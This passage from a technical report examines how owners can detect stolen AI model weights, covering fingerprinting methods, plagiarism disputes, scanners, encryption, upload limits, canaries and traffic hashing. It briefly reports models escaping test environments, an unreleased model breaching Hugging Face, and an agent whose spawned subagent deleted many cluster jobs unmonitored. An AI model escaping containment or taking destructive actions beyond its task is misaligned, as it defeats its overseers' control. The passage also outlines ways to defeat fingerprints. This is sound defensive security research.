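| Simple 4-bit rounding | 0.994 | about 1% |
| Smaller half of the weights set to zero | 0.964 | 50% |

The pruning estimate is close to published measurements. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) lists cosine similarities of 0.956 to 0.962 for three versions of Llama-2-7B that were pruned by setting individual weights to zero.

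HuRef, a 2023 method, introduced the idea of using the direction of a model's weights as a fingerprint. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) credits HuRef with showing that this direction barely changes when developers turn a base model into an assistant, but much longer training does change it. Tang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with six models that other developers had trained further. Cosine similarity to Llama-2-7B was at least 0.998 after up to 1.8 billion tokens of extra training and 0.93 after 13 billion. It fell to 0.53 for Code Llama, after 500 billion tokens, and to 0.51 for Llemma, after 700 billion. Even these scores are well above the average of 0.034 they found for unrelated models.

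The test depends on comparing each weight with its counterpart in the other model. For the same Code Llama model, the table in *SELF* gives a cosine of 0.01 instead of 0.53, and for WizardMath-7B it gives 0.025 where Tang and colleagues found 0.9996. Zhang and colleagues took the figures in *SELF* from an earlier paper, while Tang and colleagues aligned the corresponding weights themselves. Different alignment is the most likely explanation for the gap. If software compares two models as long lists of weights, one extra row in one model's vocabulary table shifts every weight after it, and the cosine drops to nearly zero.

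### Bit distance

Wang and colleagues propose a measure that works on the stored bits. For two models with n weights each, the bit distance is

D(w, v) = (1/n) Σ H(wᵢ, vᵢ),

where H counts the bits that differ between two weights. A low distance means that the models are similar.

Fine-tuning mostly changes the lower mantissa bits, whereas the differences between unrelated models are spread almost evenly over all 16 bits, except for one or two exponent bits that agree more often. This is expected because the 8 sign and mantissa bits of unrelated models match only by chance, so about half of them should differ, which gives a distance of 4 before counting the exponent.

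Wang and colleagues compared 311 models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Models from different families were more than 6 bits apart, while closely related releases such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were about 4. With a threshold of 4 bits, the test correctly identified whether two models belonged to the same family 93.5 percent of the time.

This method is wrong for about one pair in 15. Wang and colleagues wanted to compress stored models, where a wrong guess only wastes some space. An error rate like that would make bit distance a poor basis for an alarm, but the measure could help an investigator decide which files to examine first.

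Bit distance also handles quantised copies badly, because it counts the last mantissa bit as heavily as the sign. The example weights show the effect after 4-bit rounding and conversion back to BF16:

| Original weight | Original BF16 | BF16 after rounding | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 3CFE | 3CFE | 0 |
| −0.012 | BC45 | BC5A | 5 |
| 0.007 | 3BE5 | 3C11 | 8 |
| −0.028 | BCE5 | BCDA | 6 |

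The average is 4.75, above the threshold, so the test would classify these weights as unrelated even though their cosine similarity is 0.998. The third weight contributes most because rounding pushed it past a power of two, which changed its exponent and reset its mantissa.

### Singular values

Other fingerprints summarise each matrix in a few numbers called singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A small change to the matrix changes these values only slightly, and reordering its rows or columns does not change them at all.

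Zhang and colleagues multiply the query and key matrices together in each of a model's first eight attention layers. For each layer, they record the product's 256 largest singular values and 256 eigenvalues, so the fingerprint has 4,096 numbers regardless of the model's size. They compare two models by summing the absolute differences between their fingerprints.

Models derived from Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-2-7B had distances below 21 from their originals, and unrelated models had distances above 34. With a threshold of 24, the method correctly classified 99.6 percent of comparisons on a benchmark of 65 models. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it found 97.9 percent of related models. These results probably overstate the method's performance a little, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on that same benchmark. One heavily pruned version of Llama-2-7B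 scored 23.25, so a slightly stricter threshold would have missed it.

### The Pangu dispute

A public dispute in July 2025 centered on another summary, the spread of the attention weights. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), writing as HonestAGI, argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They suspected upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts (MoE), a model that uses only some of its parts for each word.

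The method computes the standard deviation of the weights in one type of attention matrix in every layer, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. Each model has four curves, one each for its query, key, value and output matrices. The method rescales each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then computes its correlation with the same curve from the other model. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927.

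That figure has to be compared with the background correlation between models. Unrelated weights have a cosine close to zero, but the curves of unrelated models often resemble each other, perhaps because attention weights tend to change with depth in similar ways. When Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models, most pairs had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so a correlation of 0.6 would not have been evidence of copying. The Pangu result was higher than this background and similar to those between models with a documented common origin.

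However, the background contained only 66 pairs, made from twelve models, and some pairs came from the same developer. If one unrelated pair in 100 had a correlation above 0.927, a sample of 66 would still contain no such pair about half the time. The comparison shows that the result was unusual, but not that the chance of a false accusation was below 1 percent.

Huawei's research division denied the claim and said it had developed and trained the model independently, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Bin Adil and Aamir add that the analysis later disappeared from its online repository and that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. The correlation is still evidence for a common origin, but nobody has settled the matter publicly.

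### A score of 0.99 between unrelated models

A second dispute shows how badly a similarity score can mislead when nobody first checks how similar unrelated models are. On 1 January 2026, Seokhyun Ko, head of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that its competitor Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko cited a 96.8 percent similarity between parts of the models' normalisation vectors.

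The values in these vectors are mostly positive, so any two of the vectors point in roughly the same direction. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine of 0.995, although they differ from their shared average of 1.0 in different positions. Subtracting the average from each leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0. The cosine after this subtraction is the Pearson correlation.

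Sionic AI later made this correction itself. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* compares the disputed pair with a model that another developer had fine-tuned from GLM and with Phi, an independent model from Microsoft:

| Pair | Cosine | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM (disputed) | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 (fine-tuned from GLM) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar (independent) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
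| Phi and GLM (independent) | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The independent model had a higher cosine with both Solar and GLM than Solar and GLM had with each other. Solar's layers were almost as similar to the wrong GLM layers (0.94) as to the matching ones (0.95). Asia Business Daily reported that Upstage's chief executive compared the original argument to opening two English dictionaries and noticing that their contents were alike. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute ended within days with a public apology and a technical check.

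Before using a similarity score to accuse someone of theft, an owner should run the same test on models known to be related and on independent models of similar design. Even a reliable score shows only that two models are related. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it doesn't show which model came first, and two models may be similar because both developers started from the same public model.

### modelDNA

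Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA in July 2026 to make such checks routine. It combines four signals: the spread of the weights in each layer, the normalisation and bias vectors, the cosine similarity of sampled weights, and singular values.

The tool reads the header of each file and then 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each matrix. It selects the blocks by a fixed rule that uses the matrix's role, layer number and size, but not its values. It therefore reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape and can compare their weights one by one.

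The blocks add up to 524,288 weights per matrix, or about 1 MB in BF16. For a model with 7 billion weights, modelDNA reads 100 to 300 MB instead of roughly 15 GB and finishes in about two minutes. Reading only these blocks loses little accuracy, since the cosine of half a million unrelated weights should vary by only about 0.0014.

Sampling also works on some quantised files. Bin Adil and Aamir tested a 4-bit GGUF version of Mistral-7B by reading 149 MB of its 4.4 GB and decoding the integers. Its cosine similarity was 0.998 to the BF16 original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. The test covered only one file in one format. Exact matching would have found almost nothing unless the owner had indexed that 4-bit version.

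modelDNA converts its four signals into a probability that the models are related. If it can't compute a signal, it fills in the average for unrelated models. It reports a relationship at 0.90 or above and calls anything between 0.50 and 0.90 unresolved. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold high because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy.

The modelDNA test covered 15 models whose developers had documented their origins, with eight possible parents. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 models that counted towards the main score, and the lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94. None of the 107 unrelated pairs reached the threshold, although the highest, at 0.66, was in the unresolved range.

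The benchmark is small enough that a tool with a true false-positive rate of 2.8 percent would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no errors on 107 independent pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir recommend reading the result as no errors at this scale. They also warn that the exact probabilities are less reliable than the rankings, because they set the probabilities using artificial models.

The two models outside the main score show the method's limits. One had been enlarged from 32 to 48 layers, and modelDNA found no match because it does not search for corresponding layers. The other was a GPTQ copy whose 4-bit integers modelDNA could not unpack. It returned no verdict on them, though the remaining signals still ranked the true parent first. At 4 bits or fewer, modelDNA also can't distinguish a quantised copy from a lightly fine-tuned one, since both change the cosine by a similar amount.

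modelDNA can sometimes work out the recipe of a merged model, which combines the weights of several others, usually as a weighted average. Because the tool samples the same positions everywhere, the merged model's samples are roughly the same weighted average of its parents' samples, and the tool can solve for the proportions. The maker of Monarch-7B had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. An owner could use this to estimate how much of a suspicious model came from protected weights, but would have to name the other likely parents.

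### Comparing what the models compute

Some fingerprints use activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. The software gives both models the same texts and compares their activations. One such method, REEF, measures how similar each text's activations are to every other text's in the first model, does the same for the second, and compares the two patterns. The models can differ in size and layout.

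Tang and colleagues compared six methods, including their own, TrFP, which measures how strongly each layer changes the activations. They used 14 source models from seven families and 56 candidates, which included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. The last two columns of the table use a threshold of 0.5 for every method.

| Method | What it compares | Average, related | Average, unrelated | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs rejected |
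|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS (from HuRef) | Direction of the weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS (from HuRef) | Products of weight matrices | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Responses to concepts | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Change from layer to layer | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

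A single threshold puts some methods at a disadvantage because their background scores differ. AttnDiff might do much better with a threshold of 0.9, and the HuRef methods would detect more related models with a lower one. A different threshold would not fully fix REEF's errors, because its scores for related and unrelated models overlap. Even after a statistical correction, REEF scored the base version of Qwen3-1.7B as more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own assistant version (0.674).

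REEF gives unrelated models high similarity scores partly because its measure is flawed. With 200 texts and 8,192 activations per text, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976, and correcting the measure reduced this to 0.001. But seven unrelated models still averaged 0.69 after the correction, compared with 0.46 when Tang and colleagues replaced the models' weights with random ones. Models seem to develop similar internal patterns when they learn from similar text, which makes those patterns weak evidence of copying.

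Comparing activations has a clear advantage when a model has been heavily modified. The next table gives the scores of models derived from Llama-2-7B. Pruning removed whole rows and columns from some of them, leaving only 1.3 or 2.7 billion weights, and most of these pruned models were then trained further.

| Method | Up to 1.8 billion tokens of training | 500–700 billion tokens | Structured pruning |
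|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | over 0.99 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.02–0.03 |
| ICS | over 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.29–0.57 |
| REEF | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.42–0.999 |
| AttnDiff | over 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99 |
| TrFP | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.88–0.999 |

After structured pruning, the direct cosine is no higher than for unrelated models, since most weights are no longer in their old positions. ICS keeps some signal after pruning but loses it after very long training. It helps to use several methods, because a copy that evades one may still be easy to detect with another.

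Quantisation and merging did less damage. Tang and colleagues could not compute the direct cosine for GPTQ copies because of how the files store integers. The 4-bit Mistral result suggests that this is mainly a problem of decoding the format. TrFP averaged 0.88 for GPTQ copies and 0.81 between a merged model and its three parents. For the same merged model, Zhang and colleagues list a direct cosine of about 0.999 with each parent and REEF scores of 0.94 to 0.96.

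An activation fingerprint can also be specific to one behaviour. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) use the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests as its fingerprint. The fingerprint's cosine similarity with the original model's was 0.97 to 0.99 after quantisation, 0.68 to 0.93 after fine-tuning and 0.67 to 0.79 after merging, while independent models averaged less than 0.01. Pruning weakened the signal much more. One pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored only about 0.3 against other models derived from the same original. Two models with their safety behaviour removed, a kind of copy that a thief might prefer, also had a weaker signal, scoring about 0.5.

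The result of comparing activations also depends on the choice of test texts. When Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models, REEF gave scores of about 0.2 with one set of texts and 0.6 to 0.7 with another. HuRef's ICS method also depends on chosen inputs, and a search for favourable ones raised the similarity of two unrelated models from 28 to 95 percent. An accuser could therefore manufacture a match, but this would be much harder if they had to fix the inputs before seeing the suspect model and let a third party repeat the test.

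### Deliberately rewritten weights

Someone can rewrite a model's weights so that the stored numbers look different but the answers stay practically the same, which can defeat a direct comparison. When Tang and colleagues applied such rewrites to two models, the cosine similarity with the original fell to 0.09 for one and 0.04 for the other. The other five methods they compared still scored above 0.99.

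Those methods survived because they measure what the weights do together, which the rewriting must preserve for the model to keep working. Singular values can have the same advantage. Zhang and colleagues' fingerprint moved by less than 0.03 in their tests of rewritten weights, against a threshold of 24. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that low direct similarity combined with matching singular values is itself suspicious, because ordinary fine-tuning would not produce it.

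Training a copy to lower its score is a harder test. Tang and colleagues did this to two models and drove the TrFP score close to −1 on the texts used for that training. The score stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret texts, and stronger attempts to lower it mostly damaged the model. Owners should therefore keep their test texts private. Bin Adil and Aamir still advise against calling any fingerprint tamper-proof, since researchers have broken several that had seemed robust.

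### What a DLP scanner would need

To compare weights directly, a scanner first has to decode the file's bytes. It needs a decoder for each number format, including the packed integers of quantised files, and it has to know which tensor is which. Matching tensors by their position in the file would fail, because many safetensors files list them alphabetically instead of in the model's original order, as Wang and colleagues found. Rows within a tensor can also be reordered. Converting Llama-type models to GGUF reorders some rows of their attention matrices, and modelDNA has to reverse this before comparing them.

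The scanner can test for similarity using a small part of the file. Ten thousand BF16 weights take up 20 KB, and the cosine between two unrelated sets of that size varies around zero by only about 0.01. A stretch from a copy as heavily trained as Code Llama would have a cosine of about 0.5 with the original, so it would stand out if the scanner can tell where in the model it belongs. The first and last 5 MB that Forcepoint's software samples from large files would together hold up to 5 million weights, ample for this test.

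Without the header, the fragment's position in the original is unknown, so the scanner would have to compare it against every position. Among a trillion positions, the highest cosine similarity arising by chance would be around 0.07, so the true match for a lightly modified fragment would still stand out. But a direct search would take about 10¹⁶ multiplications for every 20 KB, which might be reasonable for one suspicious file but not for all the traffic leaving a company.

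To compute a cosine, the scanner must hold actual weights from the protected model, which creates a security problem that hashes do not. Tang and colleagues calculate that a full set for Kimi K2 would be about 4.2 TB, so the scanner would contain another complete copy to steal. Sampling reduces the exposure. For a trillion-weight model with 50,000 tensors, modelDNA's rule would select about 52 GB, or 2.6 percent of the weights, and an owner could sample far fewer weights. The spread by layer and the singular values reveal much less, and the owner could compute them in a secure environment and give the scanner only the results.

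Activation methods require the scanner to assemble the complete model, load it onto suitable hardware and run the test texts, so they suit investigations of a file that someone has already found. Weight-based tests require far less and could run as part of a scan of stored files, or on outgoing traffic if encryption doesn't prevent the scanner from reading it.

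## Whether a scanner can read the outgoing data at all

Every kind of matching, exact or approximate, needs the contents of the suspect data. The argument that matching catches theft therefore rests on four premises:

1. The scanner covers the route that the weights take.
2. The scanner can read the data.
3. The data keeps a form that the index can match.
4. The index includes the stolen model.

Matching catches a theft only if the scanner covers the route the weights leave by, the scanner can read the data, the index includes the stolen version, and the copy is still close enough to the original to match. If each condition held in 80 percent of thefts, independently of the others, matching would catch only 41 percent. The owner can keep the index complete by adding every version it saves, and the choice of fingerprint determines how much a copy can change and still match. But a better fingerprint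 doesn't improve coverage or readability, which depend on how the organisation builds its network.

### Routes without a scanner

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. The attacks it considers include malware on staff laptops, tampered software from suppliers, intrusions into cloud services and break-ins at offices. Stolen data may leave over the company's network, from a compromised laptop or phone, or through an outside service. A scanner at the network boundary reliably covers only the first of these routes, and it cannot detect a drive that someone carries out of the building.

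Some weights are also in other companies' data centres. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places where it serves its main models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the computing providers that host them. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and protection against insiders. Those controls may well prevent a theft, but an owner's scanner can inspect traffic in a partner's data centre only if the partner allows it.

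A company can also have network connections it doesn't know about, and it won't have scanners on those. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other leading developers came under scrutiny after their models escaped from test environments. These escapes were not thefts of weights, but they show that a company can be wrong about which connections its systems have.

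### What encryption leaves to compare

Encryption combines data with a secret key so that the result looks random to anyone without the key. In one common approach, the software uses the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits, then flips each data bit that lines up with a 1 in the stream. The table shows this for the four example weights, using an invented key stream.

| Weight | BF16 | Key stream | Encrypted | Encrypted bytes read as BF16 |
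|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 3CFE | 7A19 | 46E7 | 29,568 |
| −0.012 | BC45 | C3D2 | 7F97 | not a valid number |
| 0.007 | 3BE5 | 05EE | 3E0B | 0.136 |
| −0.028 | BCE5 | 91B4 | 2D51 | 0.00000000001 |

A different key would give four different results, so the owner cannot index encrypted versions in advance.

This leaves the scanner with nothing to compare against a fingerprint. No hash of a file, tensor or 16-weight block will match. Similarity scores are no higher than for random data, and the scanner cannot recover the matrices it needs to compute singular values or activations. A perfect copy of the weights is as unrecognisable as one that someone has quantised and fine-tuned.

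The scanner can still measure how random the data is. BF16 weights carry about 10.6 bits of information per 16-bit value, while encrypted data appears to carry all 16. This difference lets the scanner distinguish an encrypted stream from an unencrypted weight file, but not tell what the encrypted stream contains. Owners also encrypt their own weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption in storage and in transit among the company's protections for unreleased weights.

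### Refusing what the scanner cannot read

A data centre can block outgoing traffic that it cannot read. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who inspects all outgoing traffic and checks that it has an expected format. A server that answers customers' questions needs to send text, and perhaps images, audio or video. The defender can block an encrypted file without knowing what is inside, because it is none of these.

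The same rule would block an ordinary, unencrypted weight file. So on this kind of server, a format check catches most of what a fingerprint index would catch, and it also works on models that nobody has indexed.

Customers' connections are normally encrypted as well, but the data centre holds the keys for its end of each connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which traffic is encrypted when it crosses the outer router, and a gateway just inside decrypts it for the servers and encrypts their answers on the way out. A scanner between the gateway and the servers can therefore read both questions and answers. Some data centres also encrypt their internal links, in which case the scanner needs the keys to those links.

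Format rules are harder to apply to research clusters, where staff install software, export results and move half-trained models between sites. The owner would need exceptions for encrypted transfers of weights, limited to certain senders, destinations and times. Before encrypting a file, the owner could use its hash as a fingerprint, comparing it with the one on the approval form to make sure that the transfer contains only the approved model.

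A scanner can also inspect a file earlier, while it is still readable. Encryption software has to read a file before encrypting it, so a scanner in the storage system or on the same computer has a chance to examine the original. DLP agents on staff computers already check email and browser uploads this way.

An intruder may control the computer that runs the scanner. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who has already taken over the model server and obtained the unencrypted weights. Such an attacker could probably interfere with any scanner on that server. A scanner on a separate machine is safer, but it can check only the data that passes through it, and a running server already has the weights in memory.

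A compromised server can leak weights through a model's ordinary answers, a channel that owners can restrict but not close. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) propose ways to detect such a server.

### Limits on upload volume

Other defences ignore the content of outgoing data and rely on the size of the weights. A frontier model is too large to leave unnoticed among normal traffic, as emails or source code can. Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposes capping the data that leaves the servers running a model, ideally at a level so low that an intruder with full control of those servers could not get the weights out over the network.

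Suppose the owner can account for all outgoing traffic except U gigabytes a day, and the weights take up S gigabytes. An intruder who hides in the unexplained part needs at least

S / U days.

With 10 GB a day of unexplained traffic, 2 TB takes 200 days and a 4-bit copy takes 50. The table shows other amounts.

| Unexplained traffic per day | 2 TB in BF16 | 0.5 TB at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 2,000 days | 500 days |
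| 10 GB | 200 days | 50 days |
| 100 GB | 20 days | 5 days |
| 1 TB | 2 days | 12 hours |

Without a limit, the same 2 TB transfer could finish before anyone reacted. Cankaya and colleagues call a 100-gigabit-per-second link typical at the edge of a data centre, and such a link could carry the data in under three minutes. An average of 10 GB a day is less than 1 megabit per second, about a hundred-thousandth of the link's capacity.

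A longer transfer also gives the owner more chances to find the intruder by other means. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same probability p of detecting the attack each day. The chance that an attack lasting T days goes undetected is then

(1 − p)ᵀ.

If p is 1 percent, a 200-day transfer has a 13 percent chance of finishing undetected, and a 50-day transfer has a 61 percent chance. The owner should therefore plan for the 4-bit figure, as RAND advises. Even that figure may be optimistic. Brown and colleagues found that much stronger compression is possible, which weakens any limit based on size.

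The limit has to apply to the whole data centre. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers, each of which sends a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 2 TB model, each server would send only 200 MB. If the owner allowed each server to send 10 GB a day, the attacker would need less than half an hour.

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks by how much time they leave for a response. A very fast leak ends before anyone can intervene. One that takes days or weeks gives the security team time to stop it, and one that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth much. A cap on uploads is useful if it slows a leak from minutes to weeks, even if it can't prevent the leak entirely.

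### How low an upload limit could go

The cap must leave room for the model's legitimate answers. Greenblatt estimated that a developer's best model might generate roughly as many tokens in its lifetime as it has weights. He reasoned that if customers used a model far more than that, the developer would do better to spend more on training a stronger one. Cheaper models for mass use can generate far more tokens relative to their size, so the proposal protects them less well.

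If a model with a trillion weights generates a trillion tokens, and each token takes about 17 bits to record, its answers total about 2 TB, the same as its weights. But Cankaya and colleagues estimate that online services add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token they stream to customers, which would bring the total to 200 TB. The model's owner could avoid most of this extra traffic by adding the packaging outside the protected servers.

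Greenblatt also suggested compressing the answers with a weaker model that the owner would not mind losing. Copies of the weaker model run inside and outside the protected area, and both predict the next token of the answer. When the prediction is good, the protected server sends very little data to confirm or correct it. In an optimistic case, a token would take 0.1 bits on average, so a trillion tokens would fit into 12.5 GB. Customers' questions never need to leave the data centre, and a model's intermediate reasoning usually doesn't either.

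Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25 percent chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could take the weights without breaching the data centre's physical security, and put the chance that limits and compression would at least be a useful line of defence at about 60 percent. These are personal estimates. Greenblatt admitted to not being a security expert and thought that developers' private usage figures would matter most.

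Physical security would have to be strict. Greenblatt imagined a building with one entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and several independent devices that count the data on each outgoing cable. The cables could be too slow to carry the whole model in a reasonable time. Even then, an intruder could use stolen access to run the model inside the data centre.

Greenblatt also suggests that the owner regularly reorder the network's neurons, which does not change its answers if done consistently. Someone who copied the weights a little at a time would then collect pieces that do not fit together. But reordering would also make fingerprinting harder for the owner, because it breaks up many of the runs that exact matching relies on. The owner would have to update the index each time or use fingerprints that do not depend on the order, such as singular values.

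### Access logs and decoy files

Weights have to be read before anyone can copy or encrypt them, and the owner can record that reading. An access log lists who opened a file, when, and from which computer, regardless of what happens to the data afterwards. A server that runs a model might read the complete weights once when it starts, so a second complete read in the middle of the night would be worth investigating.

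Anthropic combines such records with a control called two-party authorisation. An employee who needs the weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Any access without an approval stands out. The method is much less useful against an intruder who takes over a server with permission to use the weights, because the intruder's access is hard to distinguish from that server's ordinary activity.

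Logs are also useful only for the activity they cover. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, so staff found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

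Decoy files produce fewer alerts that need judgement. A decoy, or canary, is a file that looks valuable but that no authorised person has any reason to use. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes one made from a model file:

1. A monitoring service creates an internet address that exists only for this decoy.
2. The owner adds a few lines of code to the model file that look up the address.
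3. The owner puts the file in a private storage folder under a tempting name.
4. If someone loads the model, the code runs, the lookup reaches the monitoring service, and the owner gets an alert.

The alert can come from a computer outside the owner's network, where no DLP scanner could inspect anything. But the technique only works with pickle, an older Python file format whose files can run code when opened. Safetensors files contain no code, which is one reason developers prefer them. The decoy also raises no alert if the thief never loads it or loads it on a computer without an internet connection.

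An owner who uses safetensors can still place a decoy in storage and set an alert for any attempt to read it. Whole-file matching would also suit decoys because, unlike real weights, they have no authorised copies in transit, so almost any match is worth investigating. A thief who hurriedly copies an entire folder would take the decoy along with the weights.

### Recording hashes of all traffic

In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a way to use hashes without an index of protected files. They intended it for international AI agreements under which an outside auditor might need to check that a data centre runs only the work its operator has declared. The auditor should not see the operator's secrets, and neither side has to trust the other's equipment.

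The system would record a hash of everything that enters or leaves an AI cluster:

1. A device on every connection to the outside world intercepts the traffic, ideally at a point where it is not encrypted.
2. The device overwrites parts of each packet's header that could hide a message, and sends the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry one either.
3. It hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the auditor. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, to confirm that nothing else is in it.
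4. The operator stores the contents themselves.
5. The auditor can later pick any hash and demand the contents behind it. The operator sends them to a secure facility, which can check them against the hash and the declared work without showing them to the auditor.

This system uses hashes to fix a record of data that nobody has examined yet, rather than to identify data the owner already knows, as in DLP. Any change to the data changes its hash. This makes hashes poor at recognising modified weights, but the system needs that sensitivity so that the operator cannot replace the original contents with a harmless version. If each hash covers 1 MB of traffic, a 2 TB transfer produces only 64 MB of hashes.

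A company worried about theft could use a simpler version, since it does not need to protect its secrets from an auditor. If it suspected in June that a model had leaked in January, it could retrieve the January traffic and examine it with methods too slow for a live scan, such as a search for similar weights. Unexplained encrypted transfers would stand out, as would hashes whose stored contents had disappeared. This does not stop a theft, and unless someone checks the records promptly, the weights will be long gone.

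The proposal assumes that data can leave only through the monitored cables, so somebody has to guard the building against hidden transmitters and people carrying drives. The operator must store the full contents of the traffic for as long as an audit remains possible. A 100-gigabit link at full speed carries about 1.1 petabytes a day, though Cankaya and colleagues expect storage to be a negligible part of a modern data centre's costs. If internal traffic is encrypted, the device hashes the encrypted version, so the operator must also keep the keys.

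No one has yet shown that the complete device works. The software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/2,600 the speed of a single 100-gigabit link. They note that other researchers have built hardware that cleans packet headers at full speed, and estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

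### What developers say about outbound data

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said publicly that they restrict outgoing data from sensitive systems. In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. It called the limits more experimental than the other controls it had adopted. Its reasoning, like Greenblatt's, relies on the size of the weights. Setting the limits had already helped the company understand which data left its systems and why. Anthropic did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

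Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described additional controls on where data can go. Technical rules prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, even if the login is valid. According to the commentary on the August 2026 report, limits on outgoing bandwidth were still among ten listed controls, and Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which. Anthropic also stated that neither it nor any other frontier developer could reliably stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with previously unknown exploits.

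OpenAI's public statements give less detail. Dataconomy (2025) reported in July that the company had moved proprietary technology onto offline computers and adopted a "deny-by-default" internet policy, under which every external connection needs explicit approval. *OpenAI Warns Its New Models Pose High Security Risk* reports that OpenAI also named controls on outgoing traffic among its defences against cyber risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that models run in isolated environments with "restricted egress by default" (egress is outgoing traffic). In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its main safety framework, according to Axios.

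Neither Anthropic's 2025 description nor OpenAI's framework mentions matching outgoing data against fingerprints of the weights. Both companies say their lists of controls are incomplete, so either may do this without saying so. Still, the published lists favour controls that work whether or not a scanner can read the data.

Complete isolation would go further than any limit. Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether the answers leaving its servers come from a particular set of weights. As part of that project, it began to digitally sign all its internal token traffic, and this had so far exposed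 one harmless fault.

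## Recognising a stolen copy after it surfaces

After a theft, the owner has much more time to identify the copy. If the suspect file can be downloaded, even the slow search for a fragment's position in a trillion-weight model becomes practical. An AI chip performing 10¹⁴ multiplications per second can locate a 20 KB fragment in under two minutes. The owner can also run this search in a secure room, so no network scanner has to hold real weights.

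If the thief only sells access to the model, the owner can examine only its answers. An owner who prepares before a theft can make a copy easier to recognise in both situations, by hiding a message in the weights or by training the model to answer certain questions in a distinctive way.

### A message hidden in the weights

A watermark is a signal the owner adds to the weights to identify a copy later. Brown and colleagues tested one that carries a 128-bit message recording when and where a copy was made, such as in a particular data centre or on a particular server. If every server holds a differently marked copy, the message in a stolen file shows which server's copy leaked.

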